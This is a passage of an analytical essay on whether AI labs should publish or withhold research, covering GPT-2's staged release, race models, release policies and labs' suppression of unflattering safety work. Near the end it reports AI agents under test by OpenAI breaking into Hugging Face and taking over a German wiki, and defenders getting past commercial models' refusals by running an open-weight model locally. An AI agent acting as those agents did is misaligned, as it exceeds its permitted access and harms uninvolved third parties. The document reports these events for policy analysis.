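OpenAI and its partners gathered some evidence about GPT-2's risks during the pauses between releases. In August, OpenAI reported a study by partners at Cornell University in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had sometimes picked the better GPT-2 articles for the study, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a system in real use would probably need at least 99.9 per cent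 accuracy.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited credibility scores from Cornell, in which readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version already public. That comparison was reasonable for deciding whether to take the last step, but it shows a weakness of staged release. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, and several small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

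Many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI's initial decision to withhold its language model. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Lipton (2019) argued that withholding it achieved nothing because dozens of laboratories could have produced similar work within a month or two. He also criticised the publicity and quoted the researcher Anima Anandkumar's charge that OpenAI was using the danger as clickbait. According to CSET, people in AI policy were more favourable.

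Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, set out a case for release without fully endorsing it. He estimated that an organisation could reproduce GPT-2 for about $100,000. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many of the people who might defend against it could not. He thought withholding the model would give people a couple of months to prepare, but would also result in fewer defences and less public understanding.

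The delay lasted longer than Howard expected. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. Two master's students at Brown University did publish a version before OpenAI released its own, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. The unilateralist's curse would predict such a release, although theirs seems to have done no great harm.

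The experiment cannot show whether withholding prevented any damage. Misuse may have been rare because GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, as Altman's later verdict suggests, or because people had time to prepare. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Staged release also requires a lab to keep the later stages secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

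### Attempts to agree on rules

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, looked for the beliefs behind such disputes. They noted that the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, supports restricting access to dangerous systems but also calls for AI research to remain open to all. People who accept both principles can still disagree about how likely misuse is, whether withholding would prevent it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who thought GPT-2 was harmless could therefore favour its staged release as practice for handling more dangerous systems. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release on those grounds to MIT Technology Review, saying that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work. His argument looks stronger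 now than it did in 2019, because labs now restrict some of their strongest models.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also worried that restricted publication could concentrate power in a few wealthy labs and countries. They wanted established procedures for deciding what a lab releases, when and to whom, partly so that labs could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In the accompanying guidance, it asks researchers to consider who might misuse their work, what resources those people have, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. It suggests that organisations review research before publication, with a quick route for low-risk work. Conferences could let authors delay publication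 of an accepted paper. Authors could meanwhile publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text, to prove later who had the result first.

The Partnership could only make recommendations, but similar ideas have had their most visible effect at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced an ethics review and required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. In 2021 it made the statement optional, gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines, and could reject papers on ethical grounds (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*). By 2023, authors had to state on the checklist whether they had discussed possible harms, but could answer "no" or "not applicable", according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement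 requirement* (Jessica, 2024). ICML, another large conference, later required impact statements. These rules make authors think about harm, but a paper that conscientiously describes its dangers can still give an attacker everything he needs.

Researchers have not settled whether openness should be mandatory or conditional, and Smith and colleagues list this among the tensions that remained in 2026. The Partnership had also foreseen that a company might adopt a restrictive policy in the name of responsible publication when its aim was to protect its intellectual property.

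### The case for publishing by default

Supporters of openness argue that defenders outnumber attackers. Howard thought large groups were better at creating than destroying, and gave Wikipedia as an example. Having more defenders helps when many people can each find or fix part of a problem, as with flaws in open-source software. It helps less when only one company can write the patch, since telling that company is enough. If everyone has to change their behaviour, as with faked voices, having many defenders slows the spread of the fix.

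A stronger argument is that secrecy hides errors. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment, but this also limited who could work on one. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that existing antitoxins neutralised it. Lewis and colleagues take this as a warning against excessive caution. But the other laboratories found the error by examining samples, which did not require publishing the sequence first. The case therefore supports wider checking more clearly than it supports full publication.

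The harms of publishing are often speculative. Critics of withholding can point to GPT-2, because the predicted flood of fake text had not appeared by the time OpenAI released the full model. The benefits of publishing can be just as speculative, particularly when they depend on a defence that nobody has invented. A lab can usually publish a withheld result later, but it cannot take back a published one. Later publication does not help people who were harmed during the delay, however.

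Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it can do far more harm than overestimating it. Applied without limit, that rule would justify withholding almost any AI result, since most could conceivably be misused. They also offer a stricter test, which counts information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. A lab that withholds a result for fear of misuse should therefore be able to explain, at least to someone it trusts with the details, how the result would add to that harm.

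## What withholding achieves when rivals can find the same thing

A lab may withhold a result to prevent misuse. It may also do so to stop other labs from catching up, in the hope that labs will be more careful if they face less competition. This second strategy can work only if close competition makes labs careless, and only until rivals make the same discovery themselves.

### The racing argument

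Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the near term, since more people could use existing techniques and researchers would duplicate less of one another's work. He worried about the last stage before AI far surpasses people. Labs that share algorithms and code differ mainly in data and computing power, so more of them stay close to the front and the leader's margin shrinks.

Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that developers can build only once the rest of the system works, and that takes six months to design and test. A lab whose nearest rival is three months behind would have to give up first place to do that work. If a safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab with a long lead could use the safe version while looking for a better one. When more labs are near the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder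 for them all to agree not to.

The argument depends on important safety work coming late and taking time, and on the leader using its lead for safety. If a lab kept secrets and used the longer lead to earn more money, its secrecy would make nobody safer. Bostrom himself expected most groups to consider themselves exceptionally safety-minded, whether or not they were.

He also gave reasons on the other side, mainly that close competition makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Openness also lets outsiders work on safety, and they may care more about it than insiders do because they don't profit from the system's performance.

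On balance, Bostrom thought a closer race would be bad for humanity's long-term survival. He also doubted that spreading power would help, because many independent powers might fail to cooperate against a technology that any one of them could use to do enormous damage. But he thought openness looked better to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since it would probably bring the benefits sooner and share them more widely. So people who accept his analysis can still disagree about whether to publish.

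### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

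Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and the larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which matters a great deal if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and very little if they range from 0 to 10.

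Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose if each gave its best response to the others. The answer depends on what the teams know about capabilities. Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 2 turn out to have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. They score 0.6 and 0, and the stronger team wins with no risk of disaster.
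- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number, which gives 0.8 and 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.8 to 0.5, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one can see that its rival could score 1.0 by dropping every precaution. To stay ahead it lowers its own safety to 0.6, and the risk is 40 per cent.

The next table gives the general formula for the winner's safety level with n teams, and the average risk across all possible capabilities when µ = 2. Safety is capped at 1.

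| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk: two teams, e = 1 | Risk: two teams, e = 0.5 | Risk: three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ ÷ (e × n) | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Their own only | c ÷ (e × n − e + 1) | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| Everyone's | lead over second place ÷ e | 42% | 23% | 53% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because a team can then see when it has to gamble. The order of the last two rows can change, though. If skill matters little and the teams are less hostile (µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5), two teams that know everyone's capabilities run a 67 per cent risk, compared with 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

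Bostrom's argument about publishing methods appears in the case where each team knows both teams' capabilities. If the stronger team published its methods and its lead fell from 0.6 to 0.3, its safety level would also fall to 0.3 and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity. Halving the enmity cuts the average risk from 42 to 23 per cent. Publishing a paper could both narrow the leader's lead and reduce enmity, and the model does not determine which effect would be larger.

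### Should rivals know how far ahead a lab is?

In this model each team chooses its safety level once. Real labs release an AI model, see what their rivals do and choose again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this changes the result. They wrote after Amodei had called in September 2026 for labs to slow capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea.

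Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit. Each can develop its AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a steady speed between the two. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, they keep pace with safety research without any government telling them to. At risk levels between these, either can happen, and each firm may hold back because the other would start racing if it didn't.

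That threat works only if firms notice cheating quickly. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a time L before it releases a model, it can race in secret and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds. For example, if safety research moves at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and L is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed development. At intermediate levels of risk, firms will hold back only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator.

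Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are closer to the situation in 2026 than those of the older model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, danger was lowest when teams did not know even their own capabilities, and labs that constantly test their models cannot return to that state. Both papers are also compatible with a lab withholding its methods. Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal how capable their systems are, which a lab can do without explaining how it built them.

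Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The study found no difference in caution between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind and less when ahead, although that effect was weaker.

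If labs behave similarly, a secret that widens the leader's margin may make the leader more careful and its rivals more reckless. The rivals' recklessness would matter if a lab in second place could cause a disaster, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues only the winner's AI can.

### How long a secret lasts

In a note to his paper, Bostrom offers a formula that he calls too simple to be realistic but that helps in thinking about rediscovery. A team that finds an idea at an average rate of r per year has a probability of 1 − exp(−r × y) of finding it within y years. A rival that would need two years on average (r = 0.5) has a 39 per cent chance of finding the idea within one year. If five such rivals work separately, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one finds it within the year, and if that rival publishes, the idea is no longer secret.

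A rival that needs five ideas, each equally hard to find, has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding them all in a year. So a lab gains little time by withholding a single result that many others are looking for, and much more by withholding a body of know-how. This is a reason to expect secrecy about training methods to last longer than secrecy about any one discovery.

Real labs are less independent than the formula assumes. They read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they tend to look for the same things at the same time. Several groups reproduced GPT-2 within six months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives a later example from early 2025, when OpenAI and DeepSeek each announced models with comparable abilities in software.

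A rival can catch up without rediscovering what a lab withholds. It can steal the model's weights or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation is still possible when a lab stops publishing papers but sells access to its model.

Rediscovery reduces both the benefit and the harm of secrecy, though people often use it as an argument for publishing, on the grounds that the result will come out anyway. If a rival is going to publish the same result in three months, withholding it delays its release by at most three months and deprives other researchers of it for no longer than that. The decision to withhold should therefore depend on whether anyone can use the delay and on who has to wait.

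### Who waits longest

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a lab that has already built a dual-use AI. The lab can keep the AI under its own control, give chosen defenders access before a public release, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Commey considers three groups outside the lab. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies, organised criminals or well-funded competitors, can look for a substitute if the lab withholds its AI, and so can ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software. Opportunists have few other ways to get such an AI and would misuse it if it were easy to obtain.

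Suppose adversaries find an adequate substitute at rate a per year and defenders at rate d per year, so they wait 1/a and 1/d years on average. Commey assumes that these rates stay constant, that the groups search independently and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. The probability of still having no substitute after t years is then exp(−a × t) for adversaries and exp(−d × t) for defenders. This is also the share of each group that gains something from a release at that time.

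In Commey's illustrative example, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of a = 0.95 per year and defenders at d = 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year of withholding, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders have a substitute. An immediate release would have helped the remaining 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders. Withholding delays defenders more than adversaries whenever a is greater than d. With a = 0.2 and d = 1.5, the result reverses, and an immediate release helps 82 per cent of adversaries and 22 per cent of defenders.

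Even if withholding delays defenders more, it may still be the better policy. Commey measures the total value of a policy as

W = ∫ exp(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b is the benefit from using the model, H is the expected harm at each moment, ρ is the rate at which later effects count for less, and I is a one-off cost for consequences that nobody can undo, such as copies of the weights that the lab cannot recall.

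In a simplified version, publishing is better than control when a ÷ (a + ρ), the share of the adversaries' harm that would happen even without publication, exceeds a threshold θ. This threshold is the net loss that a release would cause if adversaries had no other source, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the first day. With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.5, publishing is better if a exceeds 0.35, which means that adversaries would find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. With θ = 0.75, they would have to find one within about a year. If θ is 1 or more, publishing is never better.

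Opportunists can push θ that high because they have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability. Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Control was best in 2.5 per cent of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2 per cent of those with the most. How quickly adversaries found substitutes mattered less. Control was best in 25.3 per cent of the cases where they were slowest and in 12.9 per cent of those where they were fastest. Overall, publishing with safeguards was the best policy most often, in 43.6 per cent of combinations. These figures are not probabilities, and they change a good deal with the range of assumptions. Control was best in 7.7 per cent of a narrower set and 32.3 per cent of a wider one.

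Early access for chosen defenders came second, with 31.3 per cent. It gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's illustrative values, the chance of that is 70 per cent for a one-year window. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, the chance falls to 11 per cent, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it. A long window is therefore little evidence that defenders will get a head start unless the lab also reports how fast they are deploying protection.

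### The position in late 2026

Rivals and adversaries now have good substitutes for closed models for many purposes. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on the day it announced the model in January 2025. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Raschka estimates that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models.

Judging by public models, secrecy about methods has therefore left the leading American labs a few months ahead of Chinese open-weight developers. If the lead is about three months, the safety work in Bostrom's example would take twice that long, and a leader that stopped to do it would be overtaken. Nobody can observe how large the lead would be if the American labs had published everything. These labs also compete with one another, and comparing them with Chinese developers does not measure the gaps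 between them.

Open-weight models are weaker substitutes for closed ones on the most dangerous skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was the best open-weight model at offensive hacking but still far behind the leading American models. Withholding the weights of the best closed models therefore still delays an adversary who relies on downloads, though probably by less than it would have a year earlier.

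Some evidence also supports Bostrom's fear that a crowded race would include a careless competitor. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind on safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping the two institutes develop attacks.

A danger that already exists can also weaken the case for restraint. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that remain exposed to risk even after they stop advancing. Firms already facing a severe risk have less to lose by adding to it, so their restraint depends on how fast the risk grows rather than how large it is. A lab that believed its rivals had made disaster likely anyway might therefore see little point in holding back.

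Commey's condition is harder to test, because nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to find a substitute. One incident shows defenders having to wait. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff finished the job by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which shows that an open-weight model from a rival country can shorten the wait. The incident is evidence about restricted access generally, not withheld research, because the refusals came from safeguards on models that the staff could otherwise use.

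Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when a Chinese company publishes a strong model, both groups get it on the same day. Any advantage then depends on who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a spy agency can buy more easily than a small hospital can. Smaller models narrow this gap because they need fewer chips.

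### Opening models by tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Under their scheme, most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Government institutes such as AISI would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

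The scheme fits the finding that different groups gain different amounts from a release, but it restrains only those who adopt it. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure that danger, so R1 may have been less risky. But there was no common test to settle the question, and one company could publish what another thought too dangerous to release.

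Commey's proposal for release reviews would help here. Reviewers would list the groups affected, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and reopen the decision if circumstances changed, such as when a foreign company published comparable weights. The tier would then reflect how much danger a release adds beyond what is already available.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

If only a few companies know how to build the most capable models, those companies decide who may use them and on what terms. Secrecy also helps the largest labs stay ahead. Under Bostrom's formula, a group with ten times as many researchers as a rival finds ideas ten times as fast. If the rival has a 39 per cent chance of finding a given idea within the year, the larger group has a 99 per cent chance. When an AI requires five such ideas and nobody shares any, the larger group is about a hundred times as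 likely to find all five within the year. If everyone shares ideas and the winner is whoever adds the last one, the larger group is only about ten times as likely to win.

Labs have commercial reasons to accept this outcome. Commey notes that controlled access brings a lab revenue, dependent customers and data about how they use the model, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A lab may therefore restrict more than is good for society. It may also publish too much, for instance to undercut a competitor's product, if the harm from misuse falls on other people. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models may hide their use more than it reduces the risk.

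Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing does not spread power evenly either. Once everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power. Bostrom thought in 2017 that a single company was less likely to dominate computing than to make a decisive breakthrough in secret. His view looks less reassuring given that OpenAI's leaders already expected to need billions for computing. If a single group with a powerful AI could do damage that nobody else could prevent, giving the AI to more groups would also make that damage more likely.

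Chinese open-weight models limit the concentration for now, because customers who dislike an American lab's terms can use a model that is a few months behind. But this depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish their models, and Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese government might come to disapprove of this.

A society can also restrain a powerful company without having its technology, as it does with banks and drug makers. Regulators, customers and courts can do this only if they know what the company's systems can do and what it plans to do with them. A lab that withholds its methods to slow a race can still disclose this information. If it doesn't, it protects its power from outside restraint as well as its lead over rivals.

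## Telling safety research from capability research, and caution from self-interest

A lab might be both careful and open by publishing its safety research and withholding its capability research. The public would get work that protects it, without the lab helping rivals race. OpenAI's charter leans toward this rule. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, notes that Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capability results because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The rule works only if people can tell the two kinds of research apart and labs publish safety work even when it hurts them.

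### Safety methods that made better products

Training from human feedback began as a safety method. It is hard to write code that specifies exactly what a system should do, and a capable system that pursues a badly specified goal can do damage. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to judge a system's behaviour instead. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the robot to score highly with that model. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip.

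OpenAI then used the method on language models. People ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also made answers more truthful and less toxic, but its largest effect was commercial. An ordinary language model continues a text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Human feedback trained models to follow instructions, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT later that year.

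Publishing the method therefore helped every lab make its models better behaved, and also helped them build chatbots. Researchers still disagree about whether that was good for safety on balance. The rule would not have helped OpenAI decide whether to publish, because it sorts research by its intended purpose, while the danger depends on what the research makes possible.

Research on supervising models stronger than their supervisors has the same problem. People cannot reliably grade work they do not understand, so training from human feedback should fail as models become more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI's researchers studied this by using a weak model in place of the human. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. With an adjustment that let GPT-4 favour its own answers when it was confident, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5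 on language tasks, and far better than the weaker model. The result suggests that people might one day be able to supervise systems that surpass them, which would help safety, but it also suggests a way for a company to improve a model without paying experts to write correct answers.

Another approach is to train a model to criticise the work of other models, so that a person checking a program notices more of its errors. A lab can use the same criticism to train a model that writes better code. Even tests of dangerous abilities have two uses. The public can use a good test of hacking skill to judge how worried to be, and a developer can use it as a score to improve.

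Wasil and colleagues suggest a procedure that depends less on labels. A board drawn from a lab's safety and security teams would review findings, and researchers would answer questions about catastrophic risk before publishing anything or sharing a model. The lab would keep withheld work in a private, time-stamped repository. The board could consider what a paper would make possible as well as what its writers intended, but its members would still be employees of the lab.

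The other half of the rule, that labs should withhold capability research, is also open to doubt. *Racing to the Precipice* gave a reason for secrecy, since a leader with a smaller margin takes more risks, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a reason against it. In its economic model, labs compete for a prize while their research adds to a danger they all share. A lab can get ahead by speeding up if findings stay private, but if the labs publish everything immediately, each lab's research moves them all forward and none gains a lead. In a version with three labs that stop competing, the share of effort going into research is more than five times as high if they keep their findings private as it is if they pool them.

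That result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. Any research that a lab keeps to itself restores the motive to race, and a group of American labs that pooled their findings would also have to keep them from foreign labs. In practice, labs publish only some of their work, which could narrow the leader's margin without ending the race.

### Reasons for keeping safety work private

A lab has several selfish reasons to withhold safety research. A study showing that its model deceives users brings bad press and may give regulators grounds for a new rule. Once the lab admits a flaw, customers expect a repair, which may be expensive or make the model slower. A lab that finds a better way to stop its model from leaking data or ignoring instructions also has a selling point, which rivals can match once it publishes the method.

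Labs also leave safety work unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to interest anyone outside the lab. These reasons may well explain most of the unpublished work. No one can tell from a single missing paper why it wasn't published, but different reasons should produce different patterns across many papers.

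| Reason for withholding | What an outsider with access would expect to find |
|---|---|
| No time to write it up | Flattering and unflattering results go missing equally often |
| Result too small | Independent researchers who see it agree |
| Fear of misuse | The lab publishes the conclusion, and gives the details to people who can build a defence |
| Bad publicity or regulation | Unflattering results go missing more often, and communications or legal staff ask for changes |
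| Costly repair | The result comes out only when the lab has replaced the model |
| Marketable lead | The lab advertises the benefit but keeps the method even from other labs' safety teams |

No single piece of evidence proves whether a lab withheld a finding out of caution or self-interest. A lab that follows coordinated disclosure also waits for a repair before publishing, so it matters how long the lab waited and whether it was working on the repair during that time.

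Suppose a lab finishes 100 safety studies in a year, 60 favorable to its models and 40 unfavorable. It publishes 30 of the favorable studies and eight of the unfavorable ones. Someone who reads all 38 papers will think that about a fifth of the lab's results are unfavorable, when the true share is two fifths. The lab published half of its favorable studies but only a fifth of its unfavorable ones. A general lack of time cannot fully explain that difference, though it could explain part of it if unfavorable papers take longer to check.

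Nobody can calculate those rates without knowing how many studies the lab began. Navaie therefore wants researchers to choose their main outcomes in advance, report failures and null results alongside successes, and name their funding and conflicts of interest. The time-stamped repository that Wasil and colleagues propose would serve a similar purpose if someone outside the lab could inspect it. That person could publish the two rates without revealing any study.

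Current disclosure habits favour the labs. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), machine-learning researchers usually expect more disclosure when a claim matters more, but the reverse is often true of claims about the safety of the most capable models. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading conference, require reproducibility standards for these claims. This would improve the papers that labs submit but would not affect research they never write up.

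### How the labs decide what to publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the scientists' claim that the company had added stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its competitive edge. Researchers had to persuade several members of staff that a paper should be published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management could hold some papers for up to six months and barred others altogether. In early 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones by less than six months on average, so a rival might learn little from a paper held that long.

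Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work showing its own models to be weaker, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company worried about its image would be expected to withhold unflattering results about its own models. Its reason for withholding the OpenAI research is less obvious, since publicizing a rival's flaws might seem to help Google. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a quarrel or retaliation, but people who used OpenAI's models had a reason to want that research. These claims come from unnamed scientists describing DeepMind's rules in early 2025, which may have changed since.

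Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 and said that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes him as explaining that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he could not publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier dispute in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

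Other former employees give a mixed picture. One policy researcher described a growing number of approvals, and found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. This filters out the problems that nobody can yet solve, which outsiders may most need to hear about, though it may sound like a reasonable editorial standard. A former member of the team working on the control of future, more powerful AI remembered being mostly free to publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished.

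Staff losses may explain some of the silence, since a smaller team would write fewer papers even if nobody stopped it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI were still there that August.

The sharpest dispute concerned economics. WIRED reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo notes that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the executive in charge of global affairs,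 and that the team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. A reporting line from researchers to the people who manage a company's reputation is a warning sign that outsiders can check, though none of this proves that anyone suppressed a particular result.

Anthropic's stated caution about capability results comes closest to the rule. One of its researchers said in 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though not in every case. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally very free to publish, but weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. Both accounts come from employees, and no outsider has counted what Anthropic leaves out.

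*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the labs' written promises to share the results of their safety tests. Anthropic gets the highest score, 77 per cent, for promising summaries to the public, governments, staff and its governing bodies. OpenAI gets 64 per cent. It promises to publish the factors behind major releases, but does not promise to alert anyone if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. Google DeepMind gets 43 per cent, because it only aims to inform governments of serious risks and does not promise the public any results.

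Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the safety report it had promised to publish. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model card was "forthcoming", but it was still missing a week later. Google may have needed more time to finish it, but it set the release date and could have delayed it.

### Pressure over incidents in 2026

In 2026, critics turned from unpublished papers to unreported incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared, although its leaders had reportedly known for weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).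 OpenAI denied to Gizmodo that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI's silence of several weeks could mean that it was still investigating, or that it hoped nobody would notice. The date it told regulators would help distinguish these explanations. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but would not say when. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki did not clearly count as either.

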